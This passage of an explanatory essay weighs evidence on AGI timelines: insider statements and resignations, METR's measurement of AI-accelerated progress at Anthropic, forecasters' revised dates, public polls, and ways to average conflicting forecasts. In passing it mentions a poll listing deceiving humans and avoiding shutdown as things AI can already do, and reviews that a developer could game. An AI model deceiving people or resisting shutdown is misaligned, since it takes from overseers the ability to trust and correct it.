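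An outsider who had discounted Anthropic's August statement as hype would therefore have adjusted their estimate in the wrong direction. Cotra notes that by November the company was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Misleading investors is illegal, so that statement deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings, and "may" doesn't commit the company to much.

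Loyal employees repeat the company's line, whether it favours early or late dates. Confidentiality rules let insiders share an alarming or reassuring conclusion without giving the evidence for it. A company has more reason to announce a success than a failed training run, so what outsiders hear probably favours early dates. But a company may also hide a success to keep rivals from copying it.

Outsiders should discount an insider's statement more when it suits the speaker. Suppose insiders would say AGI is close 90% of the time if their private evidence is strong and 45% of the time if it is weak. Hearing them say so doubles the odds that the evidence is strong, which would raise an outsider's credence that it is strong from 25% to 40%. Insiders might make an admission against their own interests 30% of the time if the evidence is strong and 5% of the time if it is weak. Hearing that admission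 would raise the same credence from 25% to 67%.

### What a resignation shows

Insiders' sacrifices are often better evidence of their beliefs than their predictions are. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

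People who leave a fast-growing AI company usually give up a lot of money, so there is good reason to think Coxon and Robinson meant what they said. But their complaints were about danger and conduct, not when AGI will arrive. Leaving or staying doesn't reliably show when someone expects AGI either, because a person who thinks it is fifteen years away could resign over a careless employer, and a person who expects it in two years could stay to make it safer or because their shares would be worth a lot of money.

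Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed, and outsiders can learn more about when AGI might arrive from his public estimate than from either resignation. The same newsletter reports that he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. AI can hardly wipe out humanity by 2036 unless extremely capable AI exists by then, so he must give that at least a 10% chance too. He could still think AGI will probably take longer.

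If 2% of the employees who expect AGI within three years resign in protest each year, and 1% of the rest do, a protest resignation doubles the odds that the person leaving expects AGI that soon. It is little evidence that they are right. News reports also cover the people who leave, not the thousands who saw the same models and kept working. A cluster of departures soon after staff first tried a new model would be more informative than two people leaving different companies with different complaints.

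Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down could lead to rules that reduce Anthropic's revenue, but the company would have lost far more by slowing down on its own.

### Sincere people can misjudge their own speed

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

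A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it and felt like 80. The programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, although they had just done the work and had no obvious reason to overrate the tools. Perhaps supervising an AI seems faster than writing code because it feels easier.

METR's new data from early 2026 suggested that different groups of programmers took 4% to 18% less time when they used AI, and METR thought the true time savings were larger. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to how much AI helps now, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much it helps.

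Informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack in October 2026 included estimates that AI made staff as much as 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because staff had barely thought about them, as EconoTimes reports in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If staff overestimated by a factor of 1.5, as people did in the trial, the highest estimate would still be 8 after correction, but nobody knows whether the same factor applies when the gains are this large.

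Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from how much code Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and good code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else, then research output in a standard economic model rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If research instead needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double output, and researchers would have no use for eight times as much code.

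Kwa concludes that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One reader of Kwa's post objected that a team might use the extra code to test more product ideas without having good ideas any more often. The objection seems serious, since Kwa's inference depends on the extra code being as useful as the old.

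Staff surveys can also be wrongly reassuring. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. In May METR replied that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse, and the questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests of the model and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key area of research.

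### METR's assessment at Anthropic

In its November 2026 report on Anthropic, METR tried to replace impressions like these with measurements. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a detailed account. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed the team some forecasts of how a future model would perform.

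The review had limits. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, and METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

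| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models together | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement for Anthropic, on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, and 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at its former pace. The figure across all developers is lower, which METR suggests may be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out that the finding is about "well-specified tasks". METR is unsure how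 far it applies to messier work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably contributed in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. EconoTimes adds that METR had no decisive evidence for this share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers described "signs of life".

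The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because the agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models went through a similar change in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the full benefit of reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. That would also help explain why the figure for all developers is only 1.4.

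METR leaves room for some of this, since it accepts that something other than AI helped at first. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI redraw METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI explains only half of the extra 0.9, AI makes progress 1.45 times as fast. If AI explains 80%, it makes progress 1.72 times as fast. Outsiders can't tell from the published scores which share is right, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for the 80%, among other things.

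Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report, argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to supply half, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, which in Cotra's simple model means squaring that factor, so their labour has to become nine times as productive. Each further idea is also harder to find, so she suggests the true figure is now around ten, close to the staff's own estimate of 12.

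That match isn't strong support for the Slack polls, because the result depends heavily on the starting figure. If AI progress had been only 1.3 times as fast, the same steps would require algorithms to improve 1.6 times as fast and labour to become about 2.6 times as productive. This is close to what Kwa's assumptions imply.

### From METR's report to a date of 2027

In August 2026 Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now thought such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report was their largest single source of evidence.

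They started from the inference that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
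| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods don't account for how AI might speed up research further before the superhuman researcher arrives, which is a reason to expect earlier dates. But the staff estimates may be inflated, which would make the mid-2028 date based on them too early. The dates agree partly because several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, directly or through METR.

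The filtered model gave the earliest date and deserves the most caution. Fewer than 4% of the runs in Kokotajlo's August version had AI speeding up progress this much by November, so filtering keeps only unusual combinations of inputs. One of those combinations may be right, but the model may also be wrong in a way that filtering can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, which slows the growth between May and November, the forecast moved later.

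Their argument depends on the 1.7 figure. If the figure for all developers is closer to the truth and AI's share is still 80%, AI has made progress about 1.3 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so that result would hardly have surprised him. But Lifland and colleagues are forecasting when the first company gets there, and if Anthropic is moving faster than the rest, the average across developers understates how close that is.

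Whether a superhuman AI researcher would lead quickly to superintelligence is a separate question. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling without any shortage of computing power for experiments rules out the view that such shortages stop a speed-up almost at once, though they could still stop it later. Davidson adds that if AI caused little of the acceleration, progress must have become easier for some other reason. If that means each unit of research effort now achieves more, the feedback loop is stronger than people thought.

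### What a verifier adds

Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly after METR's report, because he thought the companies had already told everyone. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

Readers could reasonably react to METR's report by different amounts, depending on how much they already trusted the companies. Suppose the report was six times as likely to appear if Anthropic's claims about its pace were roughly right as if they were badly exaggerated. Someone who already thought the claims were 90% likely to be roughly right should move to 98%, while someone who started at 40% should move to 80%. The second reader's initial doubt could have been reasonable, since the 2025 trial had shown that even people with no stake in the answer could be wrong about whether AI was speeding them up at all.

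METR is in a better position than Anthropic's staff to judge, but it isn't fully independent. It took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units companies use to measure use of their models. METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

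METR's record suggests that it doesn't just say what companies want. Its 2025 trial embarrassed the makers of coding tools, and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have been blunt. Its staff also hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they weren't looking to confirm what they already believed.

Redactions are a harder problem than bias. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold anything that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could share its broad conclusions freely. Readers can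 therefore be fairly sure they are getting METR's honest opinion, but they can't check whether the evidence justifies it.

A reader also has to allow for the possibility that the data METR saw was misleading. Suppose METR would report a doubling 90% of the time if it was real and 15% of the time if it wasn't, which gives the likelihood ratio of 6. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the data Anthropic chose to show would have pointed to a doubling whether or not it was real. The two probabilities become 92% and 32%, and the ratio falls to 2.9. Even if METR never made a mistake, the ratio could not exceed 5, because METR would still report a doubling 20% of the time when there wasn't one.

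Unrepresentative tests could mislead both METR and Anthropic even if no one commits fraud. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also said that its methods at the time would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the review.

More experts endorsing the published version would do little to fix this, because they would rely on the same team's reading of the same hidden data. A second team with its own access to the data could catch METR's mistakes, and if it also chose its own tests, it could catch some of Anthropic's. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company so that people it didn't choose could read the full report. Ordinary readers would still depend on someone else's word, but they could compare two accounts of the same evidence.

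## How the public forms its beliefs about AGI

Most people know AI from using a chatbot and from news stories about the companies that build it. Few outside the field will read METR's report on Anthropic. When pollsters ask the public how soon they expect human-level AI, the answers range from two years to never.

### Two years or never

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults from autumn 2025. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Pollsters described "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and 49% of respondents expected it within two years. The same share expected "superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, within five years. The full results, in the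 institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), list "Already exists" as the first answer option, so the 49% may include people who thought expert-level AI already existed.

In a 2024 survey of Swedish adults, 72% of respondents said AI would never lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and only 13% expected it within ten years. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports the survey, which ran in the summer and autumn. Of a random sample of 4,046 adults invited, 1,026 took part.

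Older American polls also gave early dates. For GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 adults in June 2018 how likely it was that machines would outperform the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median estimate was a 54% chance within ten years. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using AI Impacts' method, they got a 50% chance by 2026, 35 years earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. In 2023 the median American expected AGI in two years, according to the Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

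| Survey | What people had to date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, US, 2018 | Machines better than the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks | Even odds by 2026 |
| Sentience Institute, US, 2023 | AGI, with no definition | Median of 2 years |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 72% never, 13% within 10 years |
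| Future of Life Institute, US, 2025 | Expert-level AI | 49% within 2 years |
| | Superhuman AI | 49% within 5 years |

Most of these American answers are earlier than almost any expert forecast, although people often assume that the public expects AGI later than experts do. The answers also don't seem to change as the years pass. Americans said two years in 2023, and about half of them said two years or less in 2025. The definitions differ, but people may just say "two years" to mean "soon".

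### The public sample in LEAP

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts, its superforecasters and a sample of the public some of the same questions, which allows a more direct comparison. The public expected slower progress on these questions. Its median forecast for when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours was 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters.

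All three groups gave similar answers about the near future. The 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, and the experts' was 3.4. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes 1.4 doublings, so the public's two answers imply that the horizon would double in the remaining eight months of 2026 and then take nearly eight years to double again. The experts' answers imply a doubling time of about three years after 2026, which is also a sharp slowdown. (These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.)

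The public also changed its mind less than experts did about how much AI will matter. On Nate Silver's scale of technological impact, the public's average forecast for 2040 rose by 0.07 over nine months, from 7.18 to 7.25. The experts' average started higher and rose by 0.20.

### Caution, inattention or wording

Members of the public may give late dates because they are cautious about bold predictions, have paid little attention to AI, or understand the question differently from experts. Caution explains the least, because a cautious public would also have given late dates in the Future of Life Institute's survey, where half of the respondents expected expert-level AI within two years.

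Question wording explains a lot, especially in Sweden. Fors Connolly and colleagues asked for a yes or no before they asked for a date, and they counted every no as "never". A respondent who gave such machines a 30% chance would probably have said no. They also point out that their question resembles AI Impacts' question about full automation of labour. In that survey, the median researcher asked for a probability gave only a 10% chance of full automation within 50 years. The Swedish public may therefore be no more sceptical than AI researchers answering a similar question.

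Wording has this much influence partly because many people have no settled view. In October 2025, YouGov polled American adults about AI for Yahoo News. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) gives the sample size as 1,770. *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (Android Central) reports that 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. These add up to 124%, so at least 24% called both outcomes likely. Some of them may have had a way to reconcile the two answers, but more probably they agreed with each statement as it came up.

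The LEAP answers also look like inattention. Someone who expects a doubling within eight months and then hardly any progress for years should have a reason for the slowdown, such as an expected shortage of chips. People who don't follow AI may have picked a date that felt far enough off for a difficult task.

Pollsters can fall behind events too. YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), asked on 21 November, treats AI solving problems that the best human mathematicians can't as a future possibility, although AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem two months earlier.

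### Where the beliefs come from

Using a chatbot gives people some first-order evidence about AI. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026), a July poll of 1,110 adult citizens, 44% rated AI better than humans at factual questions and 18% rated it worse. On questions that need creativity, only 25% rated it better and 37% worse. People who use AI a lot gave it higher ratings on every kind of reasoning in the poll. Using AI may have raised their opinion of it, but people who already think AI is clever also have more reason to use it. Most people don't have much of this evidence, though. YouGov (2026) found in February 2026 that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly.

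In a Future of Life Institute poll, Americans said they get their information about AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators. They most often trusted university researchers for guidance on AI safety, and one in five trusted nobody. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts Altman or Amodei can dismiss his forecast of AGI by 2028 as advertising but still believe his warnings about danger, because companies don't usually promote their products by calling them dangerous.

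People who try to defer to AI researchers may be mistaken about what researchers believe. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) tested this for a different forecast, the arrival of AI that has experiences of its own. The median AI researcher gave this a 25% chance by 2034, but the median member of the public guessed that researchers would say 50%. Researchers also overestimated the public's answer, guessing 50% when it was 30%. If the same is true of AGI, some people who think they are deferring to researchers are relying on a forecast that few researchers hold.

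Party affiliation matters less to whether people expect AGI than it does to their views on most political subjects. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% of Democrats, 72% of Republicans and 84% of independents thought companies would develop expert-level AI. YouGov found Republicans more likely than Democrats to use AI and to expect good effects from it, so the parties may still come to disagree about whether AGI is welcome.

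Knowledge of AI made a bigger difference, but whether it raised or lowered expectations depended on how the pollsters measured it. They asked respondents which of 16 things AI could already do. Of those who scored highest, 86% thought companies would develop expert-level AI, compared with 59% of those who scored lowest. Among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, it was 71%, slightly below the average of 75%. The test counted deceiving humans and avoiding shutdown among the things AI can already do, so it probably favored people who expect more from AI in general.

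Fiction is the hardest influence to measure. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* lists science fiction and mass media first among the causes of public concern, but this is the authors' interpretation of their survey. Researchers would need an experiment to separate the effect of a film like *The Terminator* from that of news stories that use it as an illustration.

### What happens when people read a forecast

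Very few experiments have shown people a date for advanced AI and measured what they believed afterwards. The best example is a study by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with each group given a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

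The forecasts had little effect. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner and worried modestly more about losing their jobs than the fourth group did. Their support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation was about the same. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry by a statistically significant amount on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a warning about 2026.

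That explanation is plausible, but the result is weak evidence for it. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, two groups of that size must differ by nearly six percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The 2026 and 2030 forecasts could therefore have shifted answers by three or four points, possibly as much as the 2060 forecast did, and the study would usually have missed it. A single paragraph in an online survey is also a much weaker influence than months of news coverage.

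The Future of Life Institute's poll suggests the same, though it had no control group. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI which said that many researchers believe it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. But few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, and the dates they gave for the two were about three years apart.

Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a larger experiment, in which more than 10,000 people read different accounts of AI. Accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, but participants remained more worried about present problems such as bias and disinformation. Neither experiment tested how people react when they learn that experts disagree, although people who read several articles about AGI are likely to learn this.

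### From a distribution to a headline

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over dates, but news stories usually have room for only one date. The title of *AI 2027* gives only the year that Kokotajlo and colleagues thought most likely. Their median estimates were later, and they added a note about this nearly eight months after publication.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027 and the median is 2030. The forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that 2027 will end without AGI, but a natural headline would be "Forecaster predicts AGI in 2027". If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of that year, readers who remember the headline will probably think the forecaster was wrong.

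Kokotajlo and colleagues also simplified other people's forecasts. They wrote in their introduction that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had each forecast AGI within five years, but the news item they linked to for Amodei reports only that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027.

PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* takes its date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The same survey put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2027 at 10%, and the chance of full automation of labour at 50% only by 2116. An editor could have written "Human-level AI could arrive by 2027" or "Experts doubt AI will be able to do every job this century" with equal justification. Sceptical headlines oversimplify too. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reduced LEAP's wide range of expert opinions to a single view.

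### Concern after September 2026

Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. The Quinnipiac poll at the end of that month found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and wanted to slow its development but not stop it. In an October poll by AP and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

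These numbers come from three different questions, so they don't establish a steep rise. YouGov found 37% concerned about AI ending the human race in March 2025, its October 2025 poll found 53% who thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and Quinnipiac's figure is 73%. A person can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely. Responses to the one repeated question changed little. In September, 53% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March.

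These figures don't measure when people expect AGI, and concern about AI is a poor guide to their timelines. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm, which doesn't require AGI, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. People can also support regulation without expecting AGI soon. In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Someone could reasonably hold that view whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2080, or are concerned only about chatbots giving their children bad advice.

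## How to combine conflicting sources into one credence

A reader who has seen both "AGI by 2027" and "experts disagree" may still need one number to plan around. No method for getting one is beyond dispute, but an outsider can follow five steps:

1. Choose one definition of AGI and one date.
2. Translate each source into a probability of that event by that date.
3. Correct for known biases, and give less weight to sources that share inputs.
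4. Combine the probabilities.
5. Change each choice in turn and see how far the answer moves.

### Putting the sources on one question

Suppose a reader wants the probability that, by the end of 2034, AI will be able to do any desk job as well as a skilled professional. She uses forecasts from the LEAP panel's experts, AI Impacts' 2023 survey and the main Metaculus question on general AI. None of these sources covers exactly this event, so she has to adjust all three forecasts.

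| Source | Rough reading for 2034 | Difference from her target | Her translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 8% | Also requires a limited price and the agreement of most panelists | 10% |
| AI Impacts survey | 26% | Also includes physical work | 30% |
| Metaculus | 55% | Also includes a robot building a model car, but no long projects | 60% |

The readings are estimates. LEAP's answers imply a 20% chance by 2039, for example, and getting from that to 8% by 2034 assumes that the probability rises slowly at first. Nobody has measured how large the translations should be either. But leaving the readings unadjusted would also be a guess, because it assumes that all three targets are as hard to reach as hers.

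The reader should adjust a source's probability for bias. Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI. If she thinks this has doubled their odds, she should halve them from 3:2 to 3:4, which lowers their probability from 60% to 43%. Experts have mostly underestimated AI progress, so she has a reason to raise the panel's figure. If she can't tell how large either bias is, she may leave all the figures unchanged.

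When sources share inputs, their weights should change instead. Suppose she finds the Manifold market that copies Metaculus's criteria, and it also implies 60%. Adding it as a fourth source would be the same as counting Metaculus twice. It would be better to give the two together the weight of one source, since much of what Manifold's traders know is probably on Metaculus already.

### Two ways to average

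The linear average of 10%, 30% and 60% is 33%. The corresponding odds are 1/9, 3/7 and 3/2, which multiply to 1/14. Their geometric mean is the cube root of that product, about 0.415. Converting these odds back to a probability gives 0.415/1.415, or 29%.

| Choice | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 29% |
| LEAP counts double | 28% | 23% |
| The survey counts double | 33% | 29% |
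| Metaculus counts double | 40% | 36% |
| Metaculus's odds halved for bias | 28% | 25% |
| LEAP says 0.1% instead of 10% | 30% | 8% |

In this example, the weight given to Metaculus or LEAP matters more than the averaging method. The method matters most when one source is nearly certain, as in the last row. The geometric mean drops to 8%, which is sensible if LEAP's experts know something the others don't, but a bad mistake if they are just overconfident.

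Linear averaging is best justified when the sources depend on assumptions that can't all be true and the reader doesn't know which is right. If there are three sources and each has a one-in-three chance of being right, the rules of probability give the linear average of their estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this method for someone who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another and can't tell which to trust.

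The geometric mean suits sources that each give an overall judgement based on all the considerations. It also has the advantage of giving the same result whether the reader updates on new evidence before or after combining her sources. The forecasts from her three sources all predate METR's report on Anthropic. If she gives the report a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of AGI by 2034, the geometric mean gives 45% in either order. The linear average gives 46% if she updates each source first and 50% if she combines them first.

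Supporters of linear averaging can reasonably reply that the sources that expected AGI soon should now get more weight, because they gave the report a higher probability. With the same likelihood ratio, the weights should change from a third each to 27.5% for LEAP, 32.5% for the survey and 40% for Metaculus. The linear average of the updated forecasts is then 50%, so it no longer matters whether we average or update first.

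On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116 and the linear average 0.122, where lower is better. Both calculations gave recent forecasts more weight. Without that weighting, the scores were 0.130 and 0.138, so ignoring the age of forecasts worsened the score more than choosing the linear average did. These questions were much more ordinary than AGI, but the result supports giving the 2023 survey less weight than the two sources from 2026. Doing so changes little here, because the survey's figure is in the middle. Halving its weight gives 34% and 29%.

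### Pushing the average further

Some researchers adjust the average by moving it closer to 0% or 100%, which they call extremising. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which raises the odds to the power a. They had found that values of a above 1 improved the Brier scores of combined forecasts about international events.

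Averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, partly because of random error. Someone who ought to say 99% can be at most one point too high but many points too low. Forecasters also hedge because they know they lack information. When they know different things, the group has more information than any one member, so the average of their forecasts is too cautious.

Suppose three forecasters start from even odds and each has a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so each says 60%. Someone who had all three pieces would have odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and should say 77%. The average of the three forecasts is 60%, and extremising it with a = 3 gives 77%. But if all three forecasters had read the same report, 60% would have been right, and extremising would make the group overconfident.

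People who forecast AGI have mostly read the same reports, so their opinions may amount to only a few independent ones. Baron and colleagues also found cases in which the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the original judgements were too extreme.

Even the direction of the adjustment is uncertain for AGI. According to *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, extremising should strictly move a forecast away from a prior probability, which need not be 50%. With a = 1.5, extremising the reader's 29% lowers it to 21% if the prior is 50%, but raises it to 54% if the prior is 5%, perhaps because few technologies of this kind arrive in any given decade. Forecasters don't agree on a prior for AGI, so an outsider should skip this step.

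### What published syntheses do

In January 2023, Epoch AI combined forecasts of when transformative or general AI would arrive. It used a linear average for five explicit models and the geometric mean of odds for five sets of judgements, weighting each forecast by how much Epoch's staff trusted it. The combined median arrival year was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements.

The staff's weights differed a lot. One person gave Cotra's biological anchors model 83% of the weight, and another gave it 42%. Under their full sets of weights, the five models give a combined probability of AGI by 2050 of about 41% for the first person and 26% for the second. Epoch AI warned that the combined dates were even more sensitive to the averaging method than to the weights, and that the forecasts didn't all define AGI the same way. The dates are now useful mainly as an illustration, since they were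 produced before GPT-4.

80,000 Hours compared the years by which five groups gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving. These were 2026 for company leaders, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for Samotsvety, about 2032 for published researchers and 2047 for the superforecasters of 2022. 80,000 Hours put "some weight on all the groups" rather than using the median year, 2029, or the mean, 2032. It concluded that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility, though many expect it to take much longer.

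The review reasonably gave no number, because the groups had answered different questions in different years. It lists Samotsvety's forecast under Metaculus's definition, although the team had forecast the arrival of a system that passes a hard Turing test. But a reader could take "realistic possibility" to mean 10% or 40%, and might act differently on each.

Sarma and colleagues advise against averaging the forecasts and want decision-makers to treat them as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Likewise, a government could test its plans against AGI in 2029, AGI in the 2040s, and AGI that arrives early but changes the economy slowly. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust evidence, and give predictions of specific dates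 their lowest rating.

This is good advice for an organisation that can prepare for several futures at once. But a planner with a limited budget still needs probabilities to decide how much to spend on each scenario, and a nurse who has to decide this year whether to retrain can't prepare for all of them.

### Keeping the distribution wide

A probability for 2034 is one point on a timeline, and the same procedure can supply the others. The resulting timeline will usually be wide, because informed people disagree and many of them are unsure themselves. In early 2026 Kokotajlo published a forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. He gave it a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the likeliest term would have ignored 65% of his distribution.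 (His dates have since moved earlier.)

An outsider who gives a much narrower range of dates for AGI than the forecasters she relies on is claiming to know more than they do. She would need a reason to think that most people who disagree with her are wrong.

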